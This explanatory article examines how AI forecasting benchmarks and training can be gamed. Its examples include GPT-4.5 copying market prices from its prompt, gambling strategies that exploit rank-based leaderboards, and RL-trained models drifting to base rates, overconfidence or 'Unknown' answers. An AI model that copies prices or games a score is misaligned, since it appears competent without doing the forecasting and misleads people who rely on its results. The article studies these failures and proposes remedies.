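Nothing suggests that bot makers do this on purpose. The rejected forecasts from Metaculus' own bots came mostly from weaker models, and the website also stops people from entering such forecasts. But the rule makes an unreliable forecaster look better than it is, and its users would have no such protection. Metaculus could replace each rejected forecast with a poor but valid one, which would penalise the error while keeping scores finite.

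### Annulment and clearer drafting

An organiser who can't settle a question fairly can annul it, so that it affects nobody's score. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions (9%) in the spring 2026 tournament. Only one of the 30 was among the 100 questions that the professionals also answered, while the other 29 were among the 227 that only bots saw. Metaculus drew the shared questions largely at random, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The professionals had three days and a comment thread for each question, which may have helped the organisers fix bad wording in time.

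Annulling a question spares forecasters an arbitrary ruling, but it also erases the losses of anyone who badly misread the criteria. Like dropping events that nobody can confirm, it can raise the share of questions that resolve "yes". If the organiser annuls questions about deals that end in a vague statement, instead of resolving them "no" as a strict reader would, forecasters who applied the criteria strictly will look too pessimistic.

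Markets can give refunds instead. Polymarket once refunded traders because it believed UMA's voters had ruled incorrectly, but it refused to give refunds after the dispute over the minerals deal.

Better drafting prevents some disputes. Galaxy proposes that every market state from the start whether the event or its confirmation must come before the deadline, and what evidence will count. One added sentence would have prevented the Strategy dispute. Galaxy would also forbid later notes that change the standard, and would bar people from voting on markets in which they hold a position.

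These fixes have drawbacks. Fixed rules leave the organiser with no good option when something unforeseen happens. Kalshi tries to write provisions for every scenario and keeps the final say, so resolutions depend on a company's habits instead of a crowd's. Longer rules also give people and models more text to misread.

A precisely defined question can also miss what people want to know. In January 2026, a low probability of an "invasion" of Venezuela was correct under Polymarket's definition but would have been poor guidance for someone living near Maduro's compound.

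## How do leaderboards reward copying the crowd and gambling?

A forecaster can climb a leaderboard by repeating a market's price, which is usually more accurate than any estimate the forecaster could have made alone. A forecaster can also base many answers on a single guess, which worsens the average score but improves the chance of finishing first.

### Repeating the price

ForecastBench ranks AI systems on two boards. On the baseline board, models answer market questions without tools or the market's price. On the tournament board, entrants may use any tools they like, and the prompt includes the market's price. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model on the tournament board's market questions, although OpenAI had released it in February and the benchmark had since added several newer models.

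Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, traced this odd result to copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt (1 would be a perfect correlation). It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between forecast and price was half a percentage point.

Copying also hid how fast the models were improving. On market questions, the best Brier scores were falling by 0.015 a year on the tournament board, compared with 0.036 a year on the baseline board, where models had no market price to copy.

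GPT-4.5 was copying old prices. ForecastBench records them about ten days before forecasts are due, so a model with a search tool could have looked up newer ones. Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models may start doing this without being told to.

A model may know the market price even when the prompt omits it. Paleka and colleagues point to a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model may have read their forecasts in training or found them in a search. The model's forecast would then be partly based on the market's, so comparing the two would partly compare the market with itself.

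### What a copied price is worth

For each market question, the tournament board subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, using the market price on the day forecasts are due. Lower scores are better. If the price is 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 and ends up with −0.03, while one who said 70% ends up with +0.05. Anyone who submits the due-date price always gets zero.

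ForecastBench then converts the average difference, d, into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

Here C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. Dominus used this formula to calculate the score for copying the market price. The due-date price scores 72.26. The older price shown to forecasters has a Brier score about 0.0076 worse, so copying it scores 70.93.

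| Forecaster, August 2026 | Difference from the market's Brier score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | +0.173 | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, no price shown | +0.158 | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | +0.025 | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price shown | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| Submits the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the best AI system | −0.022 | 76.6 |

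The second and third rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench gives its own models the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, but the models still did worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged, so on average their adjustments hurt their scores. Without the price, they did barely better than someone who says 50% every time.

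Dominus also tested 527 tournament entries against the market, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because a few entries in any large group will look good by luck. About 90 entries scored close enough to the market that they might have been no better or worse than it. Even if none of them had a real edge, about two would pass a standard test for beating the market, and exactly two did, Cassi and the superforecasters. Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had singled out those two forecasters before the analysis. Taken alone, an edge as large as Cassi's would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004), and one as large as the superforecasters' would be fairly unlikely (p = 0.017).

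The test compares the 442 with the due-date price, which was ten days newer than the price they were shown, so Dominus is slightly harsh in describing them as having lost to the price they were shown. On the published leaderboard, which lists fewer entries, 88% scored no better than the due-date price and 75% no better than the price shown.

These results show how much seeing the market price improves a forecaster's score, but not which forecasters copied it. In one anonymous entry near the top of the board, 67% of forecasts fell within half a percentage point of the market price, but nobody outside the team knows what its prompt contained. Forecasters can also match the market without copying it, especially on the many market questions that are nearly settled. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and any sensible forecaster would give that a very low probability without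 seeing a market price.

The evidence that GPT-4.5 copied the price is stronger, because the price was in its prompt. A tester could settle whether a model is copying by showing it a false price, say 30 points too high, and checking whether its forecast rises too.

### The parity dispute

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had passed the superforecasters on market questions, two months after AI systems caught up with them on dataset questions. The system searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. The institute concluded that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench as a whole. It was responding to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which had suggested that the very best humans were still ahead in theory and expected parity in about six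 months.

The institute's statistics support a modest version of its claim. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These tests did not detect a difference, but that does not show that the systems match the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi leads the superforecasters by about 0.005, which is less than a third of the margin of error on Cassi's own score.

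Good Judgment replied eight days later that the superforecasters had answered only one set of questions, two years earlier in July 2024, while AI developers could keep improving their systems and entering new ones. The superforecasters had worked largely alone with little chance to update, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also complained that the institute had not followed up on its own finding about GPT-4.5, so nobody knew whether the leading systems were forecasting or "aggregating market prices with extra steps".

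Some of the apparent change in the gap between AI and superforecasters came from the index itself. In April, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed and their difference from the market was still −0.0173. The index fell because newer questions were harder for the market, which raised C by 37%. Cassi's 76.6 in August is therefore on a different scale from the superforecasters' 80.3 in April.

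In April, though, submitting the due-date market price would have scored 76.3, slightly more than the best AI system at that time. By August, Cassi was 4.3 index points ahead of the market. That is real progress if the lead lasts, and simple copying can't produce it, because copying the market price only matches the market's score.

The superforecasters and the AI entries also answered different questions. The superforecasters' market score is based on 57 resolved questions from a single round, while the AI entries answered up to 3,076 questions from 33 rounds. Dominus checked whether the humans got an easier or harder mix of questions and found that it made almost no difference. The small number of questions the humans answered is a bigger problem, because a few surprising outcomes could move their average.

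The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Metaculus has newer human forecasts, and it took more care to prevent copying. In its spring 2026 tournament, it kept the forecasts of its ten professionals private. It opened one bot question every two hours and closed each after 90 minutes, which left bots little time to learn from one another.

The professionals beat a team of the best bots by 1.25 points per question, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.247). That lead is like giving the correct answer a probability of 70.9% when the opponent gives it 70%. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead in the next tournament was only 0.26 points. Professionals took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring.

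The bots can't have come this close by copying the professionals, because they couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. They could still have searched Polymarket for a similar question, but so could the professionals. So Metaculus' results are better evidence than ForecastBench's that AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people.

Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that Metaculus' professionals are not superforecasters, and calls for a contest in which both sides answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. Alexander (2026), however, writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest open to people and bots. De Neufville,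 who works with an AI forecasting company, still thought such contests were "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head tests.

### When deferring to the crowd is sound

Someone who needs a probability for a decision but has no special knowledge of the event should usually use the market's. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, which found that the crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically off in some very important areas. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of all users has ranked in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016, so an entrant who could submit it on every question would look like one of the site's best forecasters.

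The superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw market prices, and some deferred to them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another moved toward a more confident crowd. As a group, though, they did better than the market.

Deferring to the crowd takes judgment when the forecaster has reasons to trust that particular crowd and would stop deferring if those reasons failed. A market price deserves less weight if few people have traded, or if important news has arrived in the ten days since ForecastBench recorded it. A model that repeats whatever number is in the prompt is taking a shortcut, because it ignores these differences and its score collapses when the number is removed.

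The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, according to Good Judgment. The system did about as well as the market, and wrote in explaining one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A bank that already watches those trackers would learn little from its forecasts. The system would also tend to be wrong whenever the market was, as futures traders were after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

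Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks should measure how much a forecaster improves on the crowd, and could then openly give every entrant the market's past prices. Both measuring the improvement and sharing the prices are necessary.

Suppose each question depends on two unrelated facts. The first raises or lowers the chance of "yes" by 30 points from 50%, and the second raises or lowers it by 10 points. If the market price reflects only the first fact, it will be 80% or 20% and score 0.16, where lower is better. A researcher who knows only the second fact will forecast 60% or 40% and score 0.24. If the benchmark measures the edge over the market without showing prices, the researcher trails by 0.08 and looks worse than a copier, whose edge is zero, even though only the researcher has information that the market lacks.

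If the researcher can see the price, the two facts together give forecasts of 90%, 70%, 30% or 10%. These score 0.15, which is 0.01 better than the market. The copier still has an edge of zero, so the benchmark now correctly ranks the researcher above the copier.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the ranking if all entrants answer the same questions, because it takes the same amount off everyone's Brier score. But it sets the market's score to zero, so readers can see whether the leader did better than an entrant who copied the market.

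The company Vaticinus Research makes this objection in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), calling such an edge "Brier in disguise". It estimated how much information a model's forecast adds for someone who already knows the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, leading language models added almost nothing, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round that included them. The company concedes that its measure is too noisy to rank models. Its preprint dates from June, before Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on market questions.

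The edge also depends on which questions an entrant gets. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the market is least certain, with prices near 50%. This relative performance differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An entrant who answered mostly uncertain questions could therefore look better than an equally good one who answered mostly near-certain ones.

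Hiding the crowd's forecast is simpler than measuring how much a forecaster improves on it. When Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for an opening period, it often scores the forecasts that stand when it reveals the crowd's, so copying after that doesn't help. But hiding the crowd's forecast also keeps forecasters from showing good judgment about when to trust it.

### Betting on a hidden coin

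An entrant who copies the crowd can't win a contest in which everyone can see the crowd's forecast, because all the copiers tie. To finish first, an entrant has to differ from the crowd and be right. The easiest way to do that is to take a risk that affects many questions at once.

Paleka and colleagues show this with a hidden coin. Before the contest, someone secretly tosses a fair coin. Every later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads if the hidden coin lands heads, and a one-third chance if it lands tails. The forecasters have to predict all the later tosses in advance, without knowing the hidden result. For them, each toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the honest forecast is always 50%. Two bold forecasters instead act as if they knew the hidden result, with one always giving heads a two-thirds chance and the other always giving it one-third.

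Their expected log scores per toss, where higher is better, are:

| Forecaster | Hidden coin landed heads | Hidden coin landed tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 67% heads | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always says 33% heads | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always says 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but usually comes second whichever way the hidden coin landed, because one of the bold forecasters is always right about it. The honest forecaster can win only if the share of heads in the later tosses is between about 41.5% and 58.5%. That happens in about 14% of contests with ten tosses, 4% of those with 100, and fewer than one in a million of those with 1,000. Asking more questions therefore makes a bold forecaster more likely to win, although it normally makes a ranking more reliable.

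The log score is proper, so it rewards honesty on average, but a leaderboard rewards rank. Ten entrants who all say 50% on 100 tosses will tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning if the organiser draws lots. An entrant who switches to 67% will have a worse score on average but will finish first about 48% of the time.

A real event can serve as the hidden coin. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system making forecasts in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025. One question is whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Suppose the chance is 90% if the Republicans win the election and 20% if the Democrats win, and each party is equally likely to win. The honest forecast is 55%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A system that treats a Republican win as certain forecasts 90%. Its expected score is 0.09 if the Republicans win and 0.65 if they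 don't, for an average of 0.37.

Betting heavily on an uncertain outcome makes for a bad forecast on a single question. But if a hundred questions depend on the same election, a system that guesses the winner correctly gains on most of them together and will probably top the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues point out that the system could even back the less likely winner if that result would make later events easier to predict.

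### Winning by being different

Gambling can help forecasters even when the questions are unrelated. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, which found that forecasters in human contests could improve their chance of doing very well by deliberately contradicting the others.

Suppose ten people enter a contest to forecast five unrelated events, each with a 70% chance of happening. Nine honest entrants say 70% for every event, and the tenth says 85%. The tenth gets the best Brier score if at least four of the events happen, which has a 53% chance. Had the tenth also said 70%, all ten would have tied, and a random draw would have given each a 10% chance of winning. The exaggeration worsens the tenth entrant's expected Brier score by only 0.0225 per question. Saying 100% would work less well, because that entrant would win only if all five events happened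 (a 17% chance).

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. The winner estimated the chance of winning with a set of predictions by dividing the probability that the set was accurate by the number of competitors making similar predictions. By that rule, a set with a 20% chance of being accurate that two rivals share is worth five times as much as a set with a 60% chance that thirty rivals share. One winner's account can't show how common the tactic is.

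Nobody has shown that language models gamble on purpose. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models could bet consistently, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But a leaderboard can reward gambling even when it is unintentional. If developers enter many systems with different biases, the top system will often be one whose bias happened to suit that year's events. A company that adopts the winner will then see it do worse the following year.

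ForecastBench's results give a rough idea of how much luck can improve a score. The uncertainty in Cassi's market score corresponds to a standard error of about 0.009. If 20 equally good systems had independent errors of that size, the luckiest would look about 0.017 better than it really is, which is as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market. The actual effect should be smaller, because systems that answer the same questions share much of their luck. Good Judgment reports that some superforecasters raised a related objection to ForecastBench, which allows AI developers many attempts against one frozen set of human forecasts.

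### Making gambles pay less

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Suppose each period has its own hidden coin and many tosses. Over three periods, a forecaster who bets on heads every time must be right in all three to beat the honest one, and the chance of that is 12.5%. Over ten periods, the same forecaster must be right in at least eight, and the chance falls to 5.5%.

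The test periods have to have different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates. If the system answers questions about 2025 and 2026 in September 2024, both sets of forecasts depend on the 2024 election. If it makes the second set in 2025 instead, only the first set includes a gamble on the election.

Separate periods work less well when there are many entrants. Eight gamblers can cover every combination of three hidden coins, so one of them is certain to guess all three. A board with hundreds of entries would need far more periods, and language models rarely stay in use long enough for that. Paleka and colleagues also suggest reporting how much results vary as well as their average, as finance analysts do for a fund's returns. A gambler's results would vary a lot from one period to the next.

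Organisers can also give correlated questions less weight. If 20 questions depend on one election, a weight of one-twentieth each makes the group count as one question. Metaculus gave reduced weights to some bot questions in spring 2026. When it recalculated the ranking without the reduced weights, the top ten bots were the same and only the eighth and tenth swapped places, so bets on those groups of questions had made little difference that season. But the organiser has to spot the connection in advance, and an event such as a pandemic can connect almost every question in a tournament.

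A bot can also get a high average score by luck if it answers only a few questions. In the same tournament, two bots that answered 51 and 137 questions had averages that would have put them in the top five. They finished 41st and 21st because Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores.

Metaculus also picks its bot team using questions that only bots answer, then compares the team with the professionals on different questions. This removes much of the luck from the comparison, because the results that got the bots selected don't count in it. But both sets of questions come from the same season, so a lucky bet on an event that affects both could still raise the team's score.

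Entrants would have no incentive to gamble if prizes depended on the score instead of the rank. If each additional point of a proper score earned the same amount of money, an entrant would maximize their expected payment by reporting honest probabilities. Bot makers compete for a share of $175,000 a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Sharing a prize makes first place less important, but entrants still have a reason to gamble if the payment jumps at a certain rank.

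An organiser with only one prize could hold a weighted lottery. Each of ten entrants starts with a 10% chance, which rises or falls by a tenth of the difference between the entrant's Brier score and the average of the others'. In the hidden-coin contest with nine honest forecasters, the one who says 67% would average a 9.7% chance of the prize, compared with 48% if the top score wins. The lottery removes the incentive to gamble, but it also offers little reward for skill. A forecaster whose Brier score was 0.05 better than everyone else's would have a 10.5% chance, and few people would work for months to gain half a percentage point.

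## What does a model learn when it is rewarded on resolved questions?

In training, a model can pick up habits similar to the strategies that contest entrants choose deliberately, such as copying the market or gambling on an election. This can happen without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well on the training questions.

### One update, step by step

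Many recent studies train forecasters with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems. The model answers the same question several times. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score to get that answer's advantage. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

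Suppose 20% of the training questions resolve "yes" and the model can't yet predict which. For one question, it samples forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The reward is the negative Brier score, so if the answer is "no", the four forecasts receive rewards of −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.49. The average reward is −0.21, so the 10% forecast has an advantage of +0.20. The last column shows the effect of dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does.

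| Forecast | Advantage after "no" | Advantage after "yes" | Average over outcomes | Average with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.08 | +0.58 |
| 30% | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.46 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.16 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| 70% | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.16 | −0.99 |

Without the division, the update favours 10% and 30% equally, because both are 10 points from the 20% yes-rate. The model learns to move toward that rate, whichever question in the set it is trained on.

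A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. After a "yes", which happens one time in five, the 70% forecast beats the 10% forecast by 0.72, more than the 0.48 by which it trails after a "no". The model needs many questions before these errors cancel out, and a general tendency is trained on the most questions. On average, every question teaches the model to forecast lower, while only a few teach it anything about Ukrainian politics.

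Shifting all forecasts toward the yes-rate can also improve the score more than learning to tell questions apart. If 20% of questions resolve yes, and a model's forecasts average 40% with none below 20%, lowering every forecast by 20 points improves the Brier score by 0.2² = 0.04. Learning to split the questions into equal halves with yes-rates of 10% and 30% adds only 0.01. Once the average forecast matches the yes-rate, shifting all forecasts further makes the score worse, and the model can improve only by telling questions apart. A model is therefore likely to learn the shift first, but it may learn to tell questions apart later. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage base-rate policies under some training set-ups.

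### Why dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is meant to keep updates stable, but in forecasting that standard deviation depends on the outcome. In the example, it is 0.18 after a "no" and 0.27 after a "yes", so the division shrinks the updates from "yes" outcomes more. The 10% forecast now scores better than the 30% forecast, although both are equally far from the true probability.

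Ye and colleagues derive the probability that the algorithm effectively targets. They divide the chance of each outcome by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescale so the results add up to one. Here 0.2/0.27 is about 0.74 and 0.8/0.18 is about 4.44, so the target is 0.74/(0.74 + 4.44), or about 14% instead of 20%.

The target keeps moving as the model learns. When the sampled forecasts bunch closely around a value m, the spread in their rewards is proportional to m after a "no" and to 1 − m after a "yes". The target odds are then the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. If the true chance is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model correctly forecasts 20%, its target becomes 1 to 16, about 6%. When the forecast reaches 6%, the target becomes 1 to 64, or 1.5%. If the true chance is above 50%, the same process pushes the forecast toward 100%.

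Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this runaway effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, using 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own randomly drawn yes-rate. Their minimal model received only the category and output a probability between 1% and 99%. With the division, it ended at 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and at 99% for every category with a rate above 50%. The average gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, because both versions rated the same answers as more likely.

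The effect also appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which Bereket and Leskovec trained to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration gap was 0.292 when trained with the division and 0.036 when trained without it. Ye and colleagues later ran the comparison on news events with GLM-4.5-Air. Removing the division improved both the Brier score and the log score but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred. They note that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between answers.

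This is direct evidence that a training algorithm can cause overconfidence, because the overconfidence disappeared when the researchers changed one step. Overconfidence lowers the expected score, so it isn't a shortcut. The well-calibrated version of the artificial experiment is more relevant, because that model became almost perfectly calibrated even though it could learn only the yes-rate of each category. A model whose calibration improves in training may therefore have learned only the yes-rates.

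### A 14-billion-parameter forecaster

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They later added about 100,000 program-generated questions. They went through the questions in chronological order and only once, because a second pass would have let the model memorise outcomes.

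The test set held 1,265 later questions. To limit leakage, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions originally scheduled to close before they built the dataset, and used another model to find and remove questions whose headlines contained later information.

They compared standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. In one case, the model gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, even though it had reasoned that this was only very unlikely.

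Many Polymarket questions are nearly settled, so a model can reasonably make a large share of extreme forecasts. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are harder to defend. The drop from 39.3% to 7.9% fits what Bereket and Leskovec found under controlled conditions.

Even without the division, some answers switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke into fragments. A Brier reward depends only on the final number, so it does not directly reward readable reasoning. Turtel and colleagues added guardrails that deducted reward for gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations. With these guardrails and the larger training set, 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme and gibberish was less common.

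The model scored 0.215 before training (lower is better). The best version, which combined seven forecasts from a ReMax-trained model, scored 0.190. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market scored 0.151. But Turtel and colleagues don't report what share of the test questions resolved yes, or what score a model would get by giving every question the same forecast, so it's unclear how much of the 0.025 improvement required judgment.

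A constant forecast equal to the test set's yes-rate would match the best model's score of 0.190 if that rate were 25.5%, and the untrained model's 0.215 if it were 31.3%. Polymarket's overall yes-rate is 26.7%. If the test set had the same rate, the constant forecast would score 0.196, beating the untrained model and trailing the best one by only 0.006. At a yes-rate of 40%, it would score 0.24, and both models would be well ahead. Only the market is clearly better than a constant forecast, since the yes-rate would have to be below about 18.5% for the constant to win.

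Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one share on every test question. The best model made $52 on an outlay of $433. Nearly all the profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. This could reflect knowledge the market lacked, or just a tendency to buy "no". A forecaster who always said 25% would have bought "no" in every one of those markets, and "no" has often been underpriced on Kalshi. Even the untrained model made a profit. Comparing the model's profit with that of a trader who always bought "no" would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

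Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 after, on a scale where higher is better. A constant forecast of 18.8% on every question, the yes-rate of the previous tournament, scored 22.3.

So the model was far ahead of the constant forecast before training began. Part of the extra 7.2 points could still have come from correcting a general bias, because a model can separate likely events from unlikely ones well and still forecast too high on average. Xu and colleagues propose comparing reward training with a separate calibrator that only adjusts the untrained model's probabilities, using the same data and computing power. Without this comparison, they point out, training may get credit for fixing a distortion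 that a much simpler tool could have fixed.

### Why a model learned to answer "Unknown"

On open-ended questions, a model can't drift toward the rate of yes answers, but it can still avoid a penalty by reporting zero confidence. When Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, they asked it for a short answer, such as a name, and a confidence q. Under a Brier-style reward, a correct answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earned −q². An answer with zero confidence therefore earned 0, whether it was right or wrong.

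If the model's best guess has a chance c of being right, its expected reward is

c(2q − q²) − (1 − c)q² = 2cq − q²

The expected reward is highest when the model honestly states q = c, and it then equals c². For a guess with a 5% chance of being right, that is 0.0025, and the expected reward is negative if the model states more than 10%. Declining to make such a guess gives up at most 0.0025 in expected reward and carries no risk of a loss.

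With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. GRPO also makes this behavior hard to train away. If all eight sampled answers to a question are "Unknown" with zero confidence, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Chandak and colleagues then added one point for a correct answer. The expected reward became c + 2cq − q², which is still highest at q = c, so the model had no new reason to misstate its confidence. But the 5% guess now had an expected reward of 0.0525, 21 times as much as before, while "Unknown" still earned nothing. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

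The model trained with the combined reward gave more correct answers than the model trained on the Brier-style reward alone, but their Brier-style scores on the validation questions were about the same. The Brier-only model had therefore been declining to answer some questions it could have got right, with little loss in score. The model rewarded only for accuracy became so overconfident that its average Brier-style score was negative, which is worse than always answering "Unknown".

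"Unknown" is sometimes the honest reply, and a user may prefer it to a name with a 5% chance of being right. But a model that learns to give this reply in training has learned something like a constant forecast, because it can answer "Unknown" without reading the question. There is also direct evidence that the reward encouraged this habit, since the model almost stopped answering "Unknown" when Chandak and colleagues changed the reward.

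### Training toward market prices

A trainer can reduce the noise that outcomes add to the reward by rewarding the model for forecasting close to a market's price. Suppose the market prices the question from the worked update at 20%, which is the correct probability, and the reward is the negative squared distance from that price. The four forecasts then get advantages of +0.08, +0.08, 0 and −0.16 every time. Outcomes give these values only on average, so using the price stops training from favoring worse forecasts one time in five.

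In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Amit Levy of Oxford measured how much noise in the outcomes affects training. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. An answer of 70, for example, had a 70% chance of becoming 100 and a 30% chance of becoming 0. After 512 examples, a small model trained on the true answers was right about 75% of the time, while one trained on the random draws was right about 65% of the time, no better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

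Levy had also tried training models on the outcomes of real questions from Manifold and Metaculus, while letting them look up old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models consistently settled on 50% for every question, which he blames on noise. In a note added in October 2026, he says he regrets keeping the division by the standard deviation, which he believes weakened these results. The division alone probably didn't cause the 50% forecasts, because it usually pushes forecasts toward the extremes.

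Training on market prices went better. Levy used the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, together with news summaries written by another model. The reward was the forecast's expected log score, treating the market price as the true probability. Higher scores are better. Three sizes of Qwen model began between −1.66 and −0.98 and finished between −0.42 and −0.31. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that Levy did not train, scored −0.62.

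The largest of the three Qwen models did no better than the smallest. Levy concludes that the short summaries limited all three. The scoring measure may also have limited them, because even a perfect copy of the price scores below zero. The best possible score is −0.50 at a price of 20% and −0.20 at 5%. Depending on the prices, scores that level off between −0.42 and −0.31 could be close to the best any model could reach.

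The summaries could also mislead the trained models. One summary wrongly concluded that a market on whether the Israel-Iran ceasefire would break by 11 July had resolved "yes". A trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market's was below 1%. The reward did not stop the models from relying on summaries that were usually right.

Training on market prices has a more basic limit, the accuracy of the market itself. Suppose the price is 50% but the model has good evidence for 40%. A forecast of 40% scores 0.01 worse than a forecast of 50%, so training teaches the model to ignore that evidence. Xu and colleagues describe using prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, since thin trading, herding and participants' errors all affect prices.

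Learning to match a hidden price is still different from copying one, because the model has to work out from the news what traders would think. That takes much of the same knowledge as forecasting the event. Levy checked whether the summaries revealed the prices and found exact or close figures in 8 of 1,024.

A model trained on outcomes can learn to copy prediction-market odds if it can find them. *FutureWorld* requires at least one web search before every forecast and doesn't block prediction-market sites, so looking up the odds would often be the easiest way for a model to earn its reward. The researchers acknowledge that access to these sites gives agents a substantial advantage, and they leave its effect on what agents learn to future work.

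### When a trained agent searches less

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) included the search for evidence in training in *Do Your Own Research*. Their agent, built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, could search the web, read pages and fetch financial data from before each question's cutoff date, but couldn't see the market price. They trained it with GRPO and a Brier reward on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and the calibration gap shrank from 0.185 to 0.128.

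Afifi and colleagues interpret the fall in search attempts as a sign of discipline, because the trained agent repeats fewer searches after an empty result and reasons more from the evidence it has. Some of the fall must come from avoiding useless searches. The system allowed only three searches per question, so on average at least 0.8 of the untrained agent's 3.8 attempts could not have returned anything.

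An agent that had learned to rely on its priors would also search less. Calibration improved just as much when searching was turned off, with the gap shrinking from 0.170 to 0.103, so the improvement in that version did not come from learning how to search.

The agent's score doesn't show whether it learned real judgment. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other leading models. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all five. The test was hard because it included only questions that the market priced between 10% and 90%, but the market itself scored 0.189.

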